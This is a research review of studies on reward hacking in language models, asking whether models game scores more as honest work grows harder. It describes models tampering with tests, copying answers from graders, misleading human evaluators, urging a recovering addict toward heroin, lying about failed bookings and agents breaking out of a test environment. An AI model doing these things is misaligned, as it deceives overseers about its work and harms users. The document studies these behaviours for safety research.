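In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. The average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training. On 320 new questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7.2%.

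After training, the model mostly stopped answering, and the share of its responses that gave a yes or no in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. Every response was cut off at 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising beyond that point. Responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250, and the answer was supposed to come last, so it may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid committing. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on about 35 answers.

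The paper's own measure of true reward barely changed during the collapse, staying near zero throughout. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The model got 50% right and 40% wrong before training, for an average of 0.1. It got about 7% right and 4% wrong afterwards, for an average of just under 0.04.

This is one run of one model, and it can't show that gaming beats honest work, because correctness added nothing to the score. Over the second half of training, responses scored about 1.0 on average, while a bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a bonus for correctness would have to exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to compete with a long evasive one.

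### People as evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training also fools people. They used two tasks with checkable answers. In QuALITY, the model had to choose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In APPS, it had to solve difficult programming problems. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model for each task and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

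For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they found that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they based the training reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

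Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts before and after | False positives before and after |
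|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models had barely become more accurate. The rate of false positives (wrong answers accepted) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't become lazier either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

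The models were better at defending mistakes after training. They had invented evidence before training too, but now the evidence fitted their answers, and their arguments, which had sometimes been contradictory, were consistent. Their programs were more tangled, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one case, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests, down from 58.3% before training, but it passed every test the student wrote. This is deception in the sense that the models caused people to overestimate their work, although nobody had asked them to. A detector did no better than chance on these programs, even though it was nearly perfect at finding flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into another model.

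Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used ratings from simulated users, played by language models, rather than from hired evaluators. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, to behave more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated. Within a few rounds, the model told a recovering addict to take a small dose of heroin before a stressful evening and assured users that failed bookings had succeeded. Its behaviour became more extreme as training continued and the ratings rose.

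Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user's character, and it learned to encourage harm when they described someone gullible and to give everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Gaming the ratings of so few users can add only a little to the average, so a developer wouldn't notice it in the overall score either.

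Attempts to remove the behaviour sometimes changed its form. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of making them. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles all weekend might be tiring.

The booking tool in these conversations always failed, and users disliked hearing about it. An honest response therefore couldn't earn a good rating, just as a correct date converter can't pass a test that contains a wrong answer. Honest responses faced a similar problem with the users who rewarded harmful encouragement. These experiments show that training can produce gaming when honest responses can't score well, but not that gaming gains an advantage as the target score rises. A closer test would have used a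 tool that worked for easy bookings and failed more often for hard ones.

### Selected errors and the cost of honest improvement

If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the process must be selecting the reward model's errors. This does not show that gaming has gone from harder than honest improvement to easier. With Wahi's evaluator B, gaming was easier all along, so quality fell without any crossover. Average quality can also keep rising while a growing share of the winners are gamed, as in the example where the tails of value and error were almost equally heavy.

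The fall in quality is more informative for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws from a fixed population, so the number of draws needed to find an output reflects how rare it is. If the selected outputs get worse as the sample grows, the outputs at the very top of the scale must be worse on average than those a little below. We would expect this if good outputs run out sooner than overrated ones as the score rises. With reinforcement learning, the model may have missed an honest way to reach the same score because it never came up in training.

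Even for best-of-n, an average doesn't show how many good and overrated outputs there are at each score. Researchers could count them using the data from Khalaf and colleagues, which include both a proxy score and a gold score for thousands of answers to each prompt. For any target proxy score, they could work out how many draws it takes to find an answer that reaches the target and has an equally high gold score, and how many to find one that reaches it but has a much lower gold score. If the argument is right, the first number should grow faster as the target rises. The result would apply only to random samples from one model, since a more capable model might need far fewer draws to reach the same score with a good answer.

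Wen and colleagues come closest to comparing the two routes directly. In a further experiment, they used the same training method but rewarded only true correctness, which for programming meant passing all the official tests. Correctness then improved, so a limit on ability doesn't explain why the earlier models failed to improve. But on a sample of 160 questions, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before. On QuALITY, the reward covered only the choice of answer, not the argument for it. The arguments were often unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

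These models could improve honestly but gained little approval by doing so, while training on the flawed reward gained them more approval with almost no improvement. This is good evidence that gaming was easier at the level of approval they reached. It doesn't show that gaming's advantage grew as approval rose, because Wen and colleagues report people's verdicts only before and after training. To see whether gaming overtook honest improvement, they would need verdicts at several points during both training runs, and a reward for the honest run that also covered clear and accurate explanations.

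## Whether training finds and prefers the gamed route

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model has already tried, so a model may never learn to game a measure even when gaming is the easier route to a high score. If a model hits on an exploit once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including it. The third premise, that the process favours whichever route reaches a score with less effort, therefore depends on how easy an exploit is to discover as well as on how easy it is to use.

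### Stumbling on an exploit

A common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

An answer's advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards it. Suppose a group has 16 answers and each earns 1 or 0. If eight answers earn 1, each of them has an advantage of 1. If only one does, its advantage is about 3.9. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that on hard problems an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training pushes the model very strongly towards it.

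Training reinforces a lone honest success as strongly as a lone exploit, so hard problems favour exploits only because honest successes are rarer there. Suppose a model finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, whether the problem is easy or hard, and solves easy problems honestly once in 10 attempts and hard ones once in 100,000. Training will then reward 100 honest answers for every exploit on easy problems, and 100 exploits for every honest answer on hard ones.

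*Which Loopholes Get Found?* also tested what determines which hack takes off first. Its model answered problems for an AI judge, and before training only 19 of 174,760 answers fell into any of 14 kinds of hack. The study compared two measures for each kind, how readily the judge accepted it and its "exposure", which also accounts for how often the model produces it. The first hack to take off had the highest exposure in all 12 cases of exploitation, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6.

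*SimHack* (2026) similarly treats training as a mixture of behaviours that grow or shrink according to the rewards they receive. Using data from a few coding runs, it predicted when hacks would make up at least half of a new run's attempts, with a median error of 11.3%.

Limited exploration can also favour the gamed route. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models moved around simple grid worlds where the reward did not fully match the intended behaviour. They were competent enough from the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one.

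### Loopholes of different difficulty

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the claim that models hack when exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task. They planted loopholes in mathematics and programming problems. In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The programming prompts either contained a solution, with an instruction not to use it, or came with a checker that accepted any program containing the word "else".

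The researchers wanted hard mathematics problems so that the model would explore the loopholes. They describe their filter as a pass rate "over 0.1" for an older model, Llama3-8B, which leaves it unclear whether they kept or dropped the problems above that rate. Either way, they did not compare hard problems with easy ones, so they assumed that difficulty encourages hacking without testing it.

Researchers varied the difficulty of the exploit by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with hints that either stated the answer plainly or took one, two or three steps to decode. For example, a hint might give the answer as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With plain hints, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra decoding step delayed this, but the reward eventually came close to 1 in every version.

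Wang and colleagues take this as support for their claim. The result does show that a harder exploit takes longer to learn, which matters because a short training run may end before the model learns it. But even the hardest hint needed only a little arithmetic, probably much less work than the problem itself, so gaming was the easier route throughout. To find the point where gaming stops being easier, the researchers would have to make the hints harder until decoding one took as much work as solving the problem, or keep the hint fixed and vary the problem. The model also had to write out the steps to decode the harder hints, which made the cheating easier to catch for a second model that read its reasoning.

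TRACE, a measure of reasoning effort, is meant for cases where the written reasoning shows no obvious sign of gaming. In one example, the question is how many carrots a horse can earn by hopping around a chessboard, and the answer, 0, appears just before the question. The trained model's reasoning arrives at 2 carrots, then abruptly concludes that the maximum is 0. TRACE cuts such reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time and records the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning completed.

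Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning is cut off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. A model that copies the answer from its prompt might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of roughly 0.96. A model that works the answer out might earn 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, for an area of roughly 0.28. Wang and colleagues flag a response as a hack if its area is above the average for the same model before training. In one mathematics test, this method separated hacks from honest answers almost perfectly, while a much larger model that read the reasoning did clearly worse.

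TRACE measures the difficulty gap more directly than most methods because it compares how much reasoning each route needs. But it leaves out the effort of discovering the exploit during training. It also wouldn't detect a hack that needed as much reasoning as honest work, so it can't test whether hacks are always easier. Most of these tasks were pass or fail, so the experiments don't show how the gap changes as the target score rises.

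### When cheating has to be discovered

The hints showed the model the exploit, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) the model has to come up with it. The model must combine given numbers to make a target, using each number exactly once. One file holds the problem and a space for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can also change the target or rewrite the test to accept any answer. The training reward depends on the test, with a small part for formatting, and the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

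Of eight models trained on this task by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although all eight could have passed by changing a line or two.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the answers had passed the test, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The models still hardly ever cheated after this step. Once reinforcement learning began, most of them learned to cheat within 100 training steps, and two peaked at cheating in 80% to 90% of attempts. The cheating rate stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models.

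When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated at any point in the same reinforcement learning, and it ended up solving about 78% of the problems. The two runs had the same loophole and reward, and differed only in whether the model had seen the examples of cheating, which numbered fewer than 200. This is strong evidence that a loophole can be easy to use without the model learning to use it.

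The examples also affected which exploit the model learned. With them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target to match an expression it could compute. Changing the target is closer to honest work because the model still writes a valid expression.

The difficulty of solving the problems honestly also seems to have mattered. Some models turned to cheating when their arithmetic stopped improving. But others abandoned correct solutions they had been finding, so a model didn't have to be stuck to start cheating.

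Khalifa and colleagues also tried deducting a penalty p from the reward for each cheat, so that a cheat earned 1 − p. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, even though a cheat still earned more than an honest failure. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability q, it earns q on average, so cheating pays more when

q < 1 − p.

With a penalty of 0.75, cheating yields more reward than honest attempts only if the model can honestly solve fewer than a quarter of the problems. A fixed penalty that deters cheating on problems a model can usually solve may therefore fail to deter it on much harder ones. The experiment did not vary difficulty in this way.

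### Models that were slow to hack

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found reward hacking harder to produce than it expected. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker showed which programs really worked. Some exploits needed only a particular phrase in a comment, while others were hard even for good open models. The problem descriptions contained clues to all the exploits.

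The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. In one run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the flawed checker had missed.

EleutherAI then trained models to imitate 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) each used about 35% of the new exploits. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits but differed greatly in how readily they tried them without being asked. Effort curves based only on ability would not have shown this difference.

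The slow learning does not occur with every model and set of tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a large and varied set of hackable coding tasks, and both reliably learned to hack. But the trained models sometimes missed shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers, or made little effort to exploit a new task.

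### Whether trained systems aim at the score

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether a trained system would look for exploits. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to act, which mostly concerned rubbish, bins and arm movements. The robot may later work out what the button does, but nothing has trained it to care about the button. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

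Some theorems show that reinforcement learning ends with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more thorough exploration than any real system carries out. If they applied to people, everyone would end up addicted to drugs because drugs are so rewarding, but people can avoid addiction by never trying them.

Training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward. Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then a robot that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people don't generally make that their aim.

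Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes a similar point. During training, the model never receives anything like the biscuit a dog gets for sitting, though people often make that comparison. The algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model, which then behaves a little differently. Ringer instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Eventually this produces dogs that sit on command without ever having had a biscuit or learned to want one.

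Ringer accepts that this process can still produce deception when people mistakenly approve of misleading answers, even if the model has no aim to deceive. Some direct evidence shows that hacking can begin this way. In a later experiment, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B to imitate exploits, then searched its reasoning on new kinds of exploit for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Early in training, the reasoning for 35 of its 56 successful exploits contained no such words, and these exploits looked accidental. Later, the words were missing for only 32 of 192. More complicated exploits also generally appeared later. However, the experiment used imitation training, not reinforcement learning.

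The objection therefore doesn't refute premise 3, but the premise's implications depend on whether the system has learned a habit of gaming or aims at a high score. Suppose a model has learned to pass date-conversion tests by storing the answers. If it has only learned a habit, it may store the answers to the next set of tests too, but it won't examine an unfamiliar evaluator for weaknesses. A higher target makes it game more only after further training has rewarded the change. A model that aims at the score could compare honest work with gaming on a task it has never seen, and switch to gaming as soon as honest work looked harder.

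Turner's argument is also limited to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, without planning. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for the most reward, would seize control of its own reward. A less extreme planner might generate thousands of plans and keep the one that a known evaluator scores highest. It would still tend to pick plans that the evaluator overrates, as the search through possible worlds did.

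Language models raise a further difficulty, which Turner says he had not analysed. They are trained on text about tests, graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike the robot with the button, a language model may therefore reason early in training about what the grader will reward. If this reasoning earns a higher score, training will strengthen it.

### Testing for an aim

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse.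 The grader gap is

(share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers checked the measure on a version of GPT-OSS 120b that others had trained to hack. Its gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

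Across several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, the grader gap tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The model's honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded in a late version than in an early one.

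This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward, which counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim. But it comes from one run, and Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose. The model also learned from the documents what the grader would reward, so the experiment doesn't show that it would look for the grader's mistakes. Hacking alone doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward, because it might skip difficult tests out of habit.

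To tell whether trained models game a measure out of habit or because they aim at the score, researchers could score them with evaluators that have entirely new kinds of flaw and vary how hard the honest task is. The flaws have to be new because a model might have learned to use a familiar cheat whenever it gets stuck. Models that rely on habits should rarely find the new flaws, even on very hard tasks, while models that aim at the score should find them more often as the honest task gets harder.

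A low hack rate could also mean that the flaws were too hard to find, so researchers would need to ask a copy of each model to look for them. In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS 20B used new exploits about 70% as often without being asked as when asked, and Qwen 3 32B less than 15% as often. Those models had been trained on examples of cheating, and the experiment did not compare easy tasks with hard ones. Making the same comparison at several levels of difficulty, and repeating it during ordinary reinforcement learning, would show whether harder targets make models start looking for flaws.

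## Whether language models cheat more on harder tasks

Since 2025, several groups have built tests that count how often trained language models cheat, and some of these tests also vary how hard the honest work is. The results are easy to misread because four changes can increase cheating, and they often occur together. With the date converter, the company could make the task harder by asking for a program that handles ten calendars instead of two. It could keep the same task but raise the target by moving the pass mark from thirty tests to forty. The system could fail repeatedly before it succeeds. Or the company could leave the tests where the system can read them.

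The argument about how effort rises with the score concerns the pass mark. Task difficulty is also relevant, because a harder task takes more honest work to reach any score. Repeated failure and visible tests could increase cheating even if honest work became no harder.

### Puzzles with a planted shortcut

The clearest test of the effect of difficulty is *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models three puzzles: the word game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The models could also browse a small set of files. One file held the solution, and another held the game's code, in which the researchers had planted a bug that made the game easier to win. Software recorded whenever a model read the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge whether the model had cheated.

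Each puzzle had five difficulty levels. Wordle allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest, the Tower of Hanoi went from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle was scrambled with 5 to 50 random moves. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played every level ten times, for a total of 750 games. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

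The Tower of Hanoi closely resembles the two effort curves. The player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug lets the player ignore the size rule and finish in 2n − 1 moves, by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest to its destination and stacking the others on top of it. The bug reduces the number of moves from 7 to 5 with three disks, and from 127 to 13 with seven. The saving grows from 2 moves to 114, while the bug is no harder to find.

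Adding disks still changes the task rather than the target. Allowing fewer guesses in Wordle is closer to raising the target, because the player still has to find the same kind of word. Winning honestly in two guesses is mostly luck, but opening the solution file takes no more effort, since browsing the files doesn't use up a guess. Harder versions of the other two puzzles also take more moves, which gives a model more chances to come across the files, but harder games of Wordle are shorter, so a rise in cheating there can't come from longer play.

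Ten games per level is a small sample. If a model cheats in three of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from any one level to the next. The count also includes models that opened the solution file out of curiosity, though the instructions did not forbid opening it. Roth and colleagues reply that many models described what they were doing as cheating or exploiting a bug. In sessions of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again.

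The researchers also varied how hard it was to cheat. They made the Wordle solution harder to find in six steps, from telling the model where the file was to encrypting it among many irrelevant files. Three models cheated less and less as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always cheated when told the location and never when they had to look for it. The hack rate therefore depends on both how hard the task is and how hard it is to cheat, as the argument predicts.

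Pressure had much less effect. Some prompts only told the models to win, others promised rewards and punishments, and the most extreme warned that another model would replace them if they lost. The hack rate hardly changed across these prompts, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under more pressure. For people who miss goals, pressure and difficulty often rise together, but the researchers could change one without the other. However, a threat in a prompt may not affect a model the way fear of dismissal affects an employee.

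### Harder versions of the same job

Puzzles are very different from most work that people give to AI systems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The models used ordinary programming tools and could find shortcuts. One job was to search a large log for certain records. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls (single actions such as running a command). OpenAI's o3 finished in two by copying the answer from the grader's index.

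Each job had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more decoys and more hidden checks, but Thaman kept the shortcuts the same. The median honest success took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
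| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. If difficulty made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 times. On average the rate doubled, as did the number of tool calls that honest work required. Thaman concludes that models exploit shortcuts when these are simpler than honest solutions.

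The rise from zero for either Claude model could be chance. The hard versions also changed several things at once, so tighter time limits or extra decoys might explain part of the increase. And the reported percentages can't be simple shares of the runs Thaman describes, which makes small differences hard to trust. Each model did at most 60 single steps and 35 longer chains of any one kind of job, so one exploit should come to at least 1%, yet DeepSeek-V3 has a reported rate of 0.4% on one kind.

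Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero is especially useful because the Chinese company DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to use loopholes. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of standard runs and V3 in 0.6%. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

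Training mattered more than difficulty in this comparison, since R1-Zero cheated far more on standard jobs than V3 did on hard ones. Which model was more sensitive to difficulty depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. R1-Zero's cheating rate rose by 8.4 points, compared with 3.3 for V3, but V3's rate became 6.5 times as high, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero.

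### Tasks with no honest solution

If a task has no honest solution, the difficulty gap is infinite. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests of existing coding tasks until they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might expect 5 where the instructions clearly imply 4. Any program that passes breaks the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test.

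GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, when one expected answer was wrong. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench that had the same kind of change. Honest success was impossible in both cases, so the effort honest work takes can't explain the difference. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and gave the model more tools, which may have made the wrong answer harder to notice or cheating easier.

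The instructions also affected how often models cheated. On the short puzzles with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, some models cheated far less when they could end the task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

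The difficulty curves compare two ways of reaching a score, but they leave out the option of reporting that the score can't be reached. If this is an acceptable way to finish, even an infinite difficulty gap need not lead to cheating.

Impossible tasks also turn up by accident. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. A few of these tests followed a pattern that an agent could guess, but others were arbitrary, and an agent could pass those only by storing the expected answers or changing the tests.

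| Agent | Stored test answers, 145 sound problems | Stored test answers, 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

The agents stored answers in 9 of 27 attempts at flawed problems and in 4 of 435 attempts at sound ones. The difference is large, though nine problems is a tiny sample. All the sound problems came from the benchmark's hardest category, so difficulty alone caused little of this kind of cheating.

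In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found less cheating where honest success was impossible. They asked seven agents to build models that predict a value from a table of data, and scored the predictions on a public test set. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it from the other columns. In another, the test contained near-copies of training rows. In the last, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50%. They used a hidden test set without the shortcuts to tell which gains were real.

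AI judges classified 82.5% of runs as cheating on the task with repeated users, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips. If only the difficulty gap mattered, the coin flips should have produced the most cheating. Their rate was low partly because agents often used the public test labels to choose between models, which the judges counted as cheating only if the final program relied on the labels. The shortcuts in the other two tasks also look more like ordinary data analysis, since a user's past values are often a sensible way to predict the next one.

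Prasad and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Overall, the cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. They think this is because a real pattern is easier to find in a larger table. The rate didn't fall on the task with repeated users, where the lookup was still the easiest way to get a high score. A better honest method doesn't help much if the public test rewards something only the shortcut can provide.

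### Repeated failure

A model working on a hard task usually fails several times, and failure might encourage cheating even if the task gets no harder. ImpossibleBench gives some evidence of this. When models could submit up to ten times and were told which tests had failed, their average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, although the tasks were equally impossible on every attempt. But more attempts also give models more opportunities to cheat, so the rise may not be a reaction to failure.

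Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked inside three open models for a signal that a task was going badly. They had each model write short stories in which an everyday job, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories didn't mention cheating. As a model reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations for stories where the job went well from those for stories where it went badly, and used the difference as a measure of "task badness".

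They then checked whether the measure responded to failure by giving the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The measure rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

On an ImpossibleBench task, the signal in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model cheated. In runs without cheating, it hardly changed over a similar period. When one run of each kind was compared, the rise was larger in the cheating run 77% of the time. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated. After the model tampered with the tests, the signal fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks.

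To test whether the signal helps cause cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted some of it from the activations while the model worked. This lowered the cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%. On another task, adding the signal raised the rate from 41% to 87%. Subtracting a random direction made no difference, and subtracting a signal for desperation lowered the rate on the first task only to 64%.

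Subtracting more reduced cheating to zero, but mainly because the model stopped recognising failure. In 13 of 20 runs at the strongest setting, it repeatedly claimed that the tests had passed just after reading that they had failed. At the weaker setting, where the cheating rate was 39%, the model still pointed out that the tests contradicted each other, and it kept trying honest fixes for longer instead of cheating.

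This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the argument about relative effort. The model still identified that honest work couldn't succeed, and the exploit was no harder to use, yet it cheated less than half as often. Something besides the relative effort of honest work and cheating must affect when a model cheats. The subtraction was about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack, so the natural signal probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

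The pattern didn't hold for every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. Subtracting it still reduced cheating on programming problems from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 42% to 20%. On a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, changing the signal had no effect. Most runs that copied did so after one rejection or none, and the instructions left it unclear whether copying was allowed.

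In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a very difficult cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think that repeated failure could contribute to incidents like this, but they didn't study these agents. A single incident also can't show whether an easier test would have prevented it.

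### Seeing how the score is calculated

Models may also cheat more on a hard test simply because they can see how it works. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares an early version of o3 on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection that includes many software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

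The higher rate of cheating on RE-Bench may not be due only to its greater difficulty. o3 could also read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which METR suggests made the function easier to get round and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The software used to run the model also differed between the two sets of tasks. METR lists all three differences as possible explanations and doesn't say how much each contributed.

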